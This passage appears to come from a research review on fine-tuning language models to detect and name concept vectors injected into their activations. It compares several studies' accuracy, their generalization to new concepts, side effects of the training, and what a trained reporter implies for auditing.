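The model detects vectors that point in nearly the same direction as those from training and misses the others. Rivera and Africa conclude that it learned to recognize a family of directions rather than disturbances in general. Part of that result comes from the training data, which taught the models to answer "no" to random noise. The 1% may also have occurred because a principal component can miss the concept entirely, as shown earlier, and "no" would then be a reasonable answer. To decide between these explanations, an experimenter would have to check whether the missed vectors make the model write about the concept.

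The fine-tuning had side effects large enough to matter to anyone studying the original model. Gemma's score fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on MMLU, the knowledge test, and from 82.8% to 13.0% on a set of school mathematics problems. Detecting an injection also didn't help the models resist it. When the researchers steered Gemma toward a wrong answer, it gave that answer 39.6% of the time after the training, up from 14.1% before.

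Hahami and colleagues trained small Llama models to find the altered sentence among ten. They rejected yes-or-no questions because of the general push toward "yes". The smallest model, with about 1 billion parameters, improved its average accuracy across layers and strengths from 9.6% to 60.6%, compared with 10% for chance. When trained on random noise instead of concept vectors, it reached only 14.9%. In one variant the model also learned to name the concept, but the main results don't include a score for naming. Every trial contains an injection, so the task can't measure false alarms.

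They report that the skill carries over to judging which of two injections is stronger, a task absent from the training. For the smallest model, the variant with naming raised the average score from 30.2%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, to 52.2%. At the best layer and strength, the score rose from 49.9% to 100%, but this larger gain depends on picking the setting afterwards. The same variant left the 3-billion-parameter model's average unchanged at 41.6%.

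### Reading activations or recognizing a kind of vector

After such training, a model that passes could have learned to put its activations into words in general, or only to respond to one kind of added vector. *Can LLMs Introspect?* sets fine-tuned models aside because training may install a mechanism that serves only the test.

The 71.2% score on new concepts is the best evidence that the model learned something more general than a lookup table of the 500 training vectors. Such a table could not produce a name that was never in it, so the model must be using its existing knowledge of what a direction means. But the vectors may partly encode a plan to say the word, in which case the training only had to teach the model where to put the word.

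Ferrara's results show that a trained reporter may identify only the directions it was trained on. After training on 80 tasks, a fine-tuned reporter identified the injected state on all 40 held-out tasks, although the visible text was the same in every condition. Ferrara then trained reporters on six directions, including pain, fear and bread, and tested them on five new ones. The Qwen reporter was right on every held-out task for the trained directions, but only 0% to 6% of the time for the new ones. It called sadness "pain" in every trial and anger "fear" in 70%, in both cases choosing the closest trained direction. An auditor who saw only the first result would trust the reporter and then get confident wrong answers about states missing from its training.

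The reporter's failure may come more from how it answers than from how it reads the activations. "Anger" was among the options during training but was never correct, so training discouraged the reporter from choosing it. When Ferrara switched to a first-person question that the reporter had not trained on, the reporter named anger correctly in 51% of trials and sadness in 17.5%. The Llama reporter stayed at 0%. Rivera and Africa's models trained on 500 concepts instead of six, which probably explains much of the difference in how well the two studies' models handled new concepts.

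*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trains models to report on signals inside their own network. The skill carried over to new token positions but not to neurons or layers absent from the training. A trained reporter therefore needs tests with new layers and new recipes for the vector as well as new concepts, preferably changing one at a time so that a failure has a clear cause. It also needs tests where the known answer doesn't come from an added vector, such as a secret word taught to the model by fine-tuning.

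The same doubt applies to only some verbalizers. Bazzani and Mossing's autoencoders learned from ordinary activations, so when they name an injected concept, they can't be repeating a response learned from injections. SAEVerbalizer learned to label isolated directions from a dictionary, so its scores on other directions from that dictionary are more like Rivera and Africa's results on held-out concepts. They are good evidence that it can label new vectors of the same kind, but weak evidence that it can describe the mixed activations a model produces in ordinary use.
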